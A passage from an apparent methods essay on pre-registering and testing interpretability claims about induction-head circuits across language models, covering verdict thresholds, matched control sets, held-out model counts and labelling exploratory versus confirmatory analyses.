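| Confirmation | Both scores must hold on 500 new random sequences |
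| Causal test | Hiding the records from the later heads' search removes at least half of the model's advantage on repeated text |
| Baselines | The damage exceeds that from at least 191 of 200 matched sets of heads; an untrained copy of the model fails the whole test |
| Ceiling | At least 19 of 20 repeated searches, each with new sequences, give the same verdict |
| Known cases | The test accepts the small models and rejects a network built to use positions |
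| Universal | All 16 held-out models pass |
| Not universal | Nine or fewer pass |
| Undecided | 10 to 15 pass |

The row on units and levels prevents the researcher from switching to a weaker claim after seeing the result. If half of the models pass positions along, the researcher can still report that every model continues repeated text, but can't count that as confirmation of the claim about the route.

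The 200 matched sets make the causal test harder to pass than sets of random heads would. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used matched controls, drawn from heads in the same layers with similar measured properties. The chosen heads stood out from them clearly in one 160-million-parameter language model, but less clearly in a separately trained model of the same size.

A single control set isn't enough to estimate the chance level. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one random set of heads from Pythia 1B gave a score of 36 per cent on the induction test, but eight further random sets averaged 8 per cent, and none exceeded 28 per cent.

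The cut-off for each verdict depends on the number of models. If exactly 80 per cent of families used the route, the chance that all 16 held-out models used it would be about 3 per cent, as would the chance that nine or fewer did. A single exception among the 16 therefore leaves the claim undecided. With 22, the claim could be supported despite one exception. These figures are optimistic because they treat the families as independent, and a survey's effective sample size is usually smaller than its number of models.

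Looser rules let more properties pass. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026), a study of how trained transformers adapt to new tasks, registered a rule that kept a property if it held in at least four of six development models and then in at least two of three held-out models. A property found in half of all models would pass both stages about 17 per cent of the time. That rate may be acceptable for deciding what to study further, but not for calling a property universal.

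*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts from such rules work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them, as long as the researcher labels it as such and confirms its findings on something new. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* labels each of its analyses as pre-registered, exploratory, pilot or post hoc.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* found its best shortcut for predicting which feature pairs would pass the causal test only after the registered comparisons. The registered rule was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while the new rule, based on what the two features add to the layer, was wrong for 23 to 34. The study marks the new rule as post hoc and then reports a test on a fresh sample of features, where it again made fewer errors (32 to 38, against 58 to 63). Those features came from the same dictionaries, so the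 rule still needs a test on new dictionaries. *Natural Ungrokking* reserves three training runs for this kind of test, which the researchers have completed but never evaluated.

A model no longer counts as held out once it influences the method. Under the strict rule in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of AI agents, a model loses its held-out status if the researchers change the testing software after running that model. If the prefix-matching test in the circuit protocol broke on a held-out model's unfamiliar tokenizer, the researcher could repair the test, but would then have to move the model to the development group and replace it with one from a family that nobody had yet examined.
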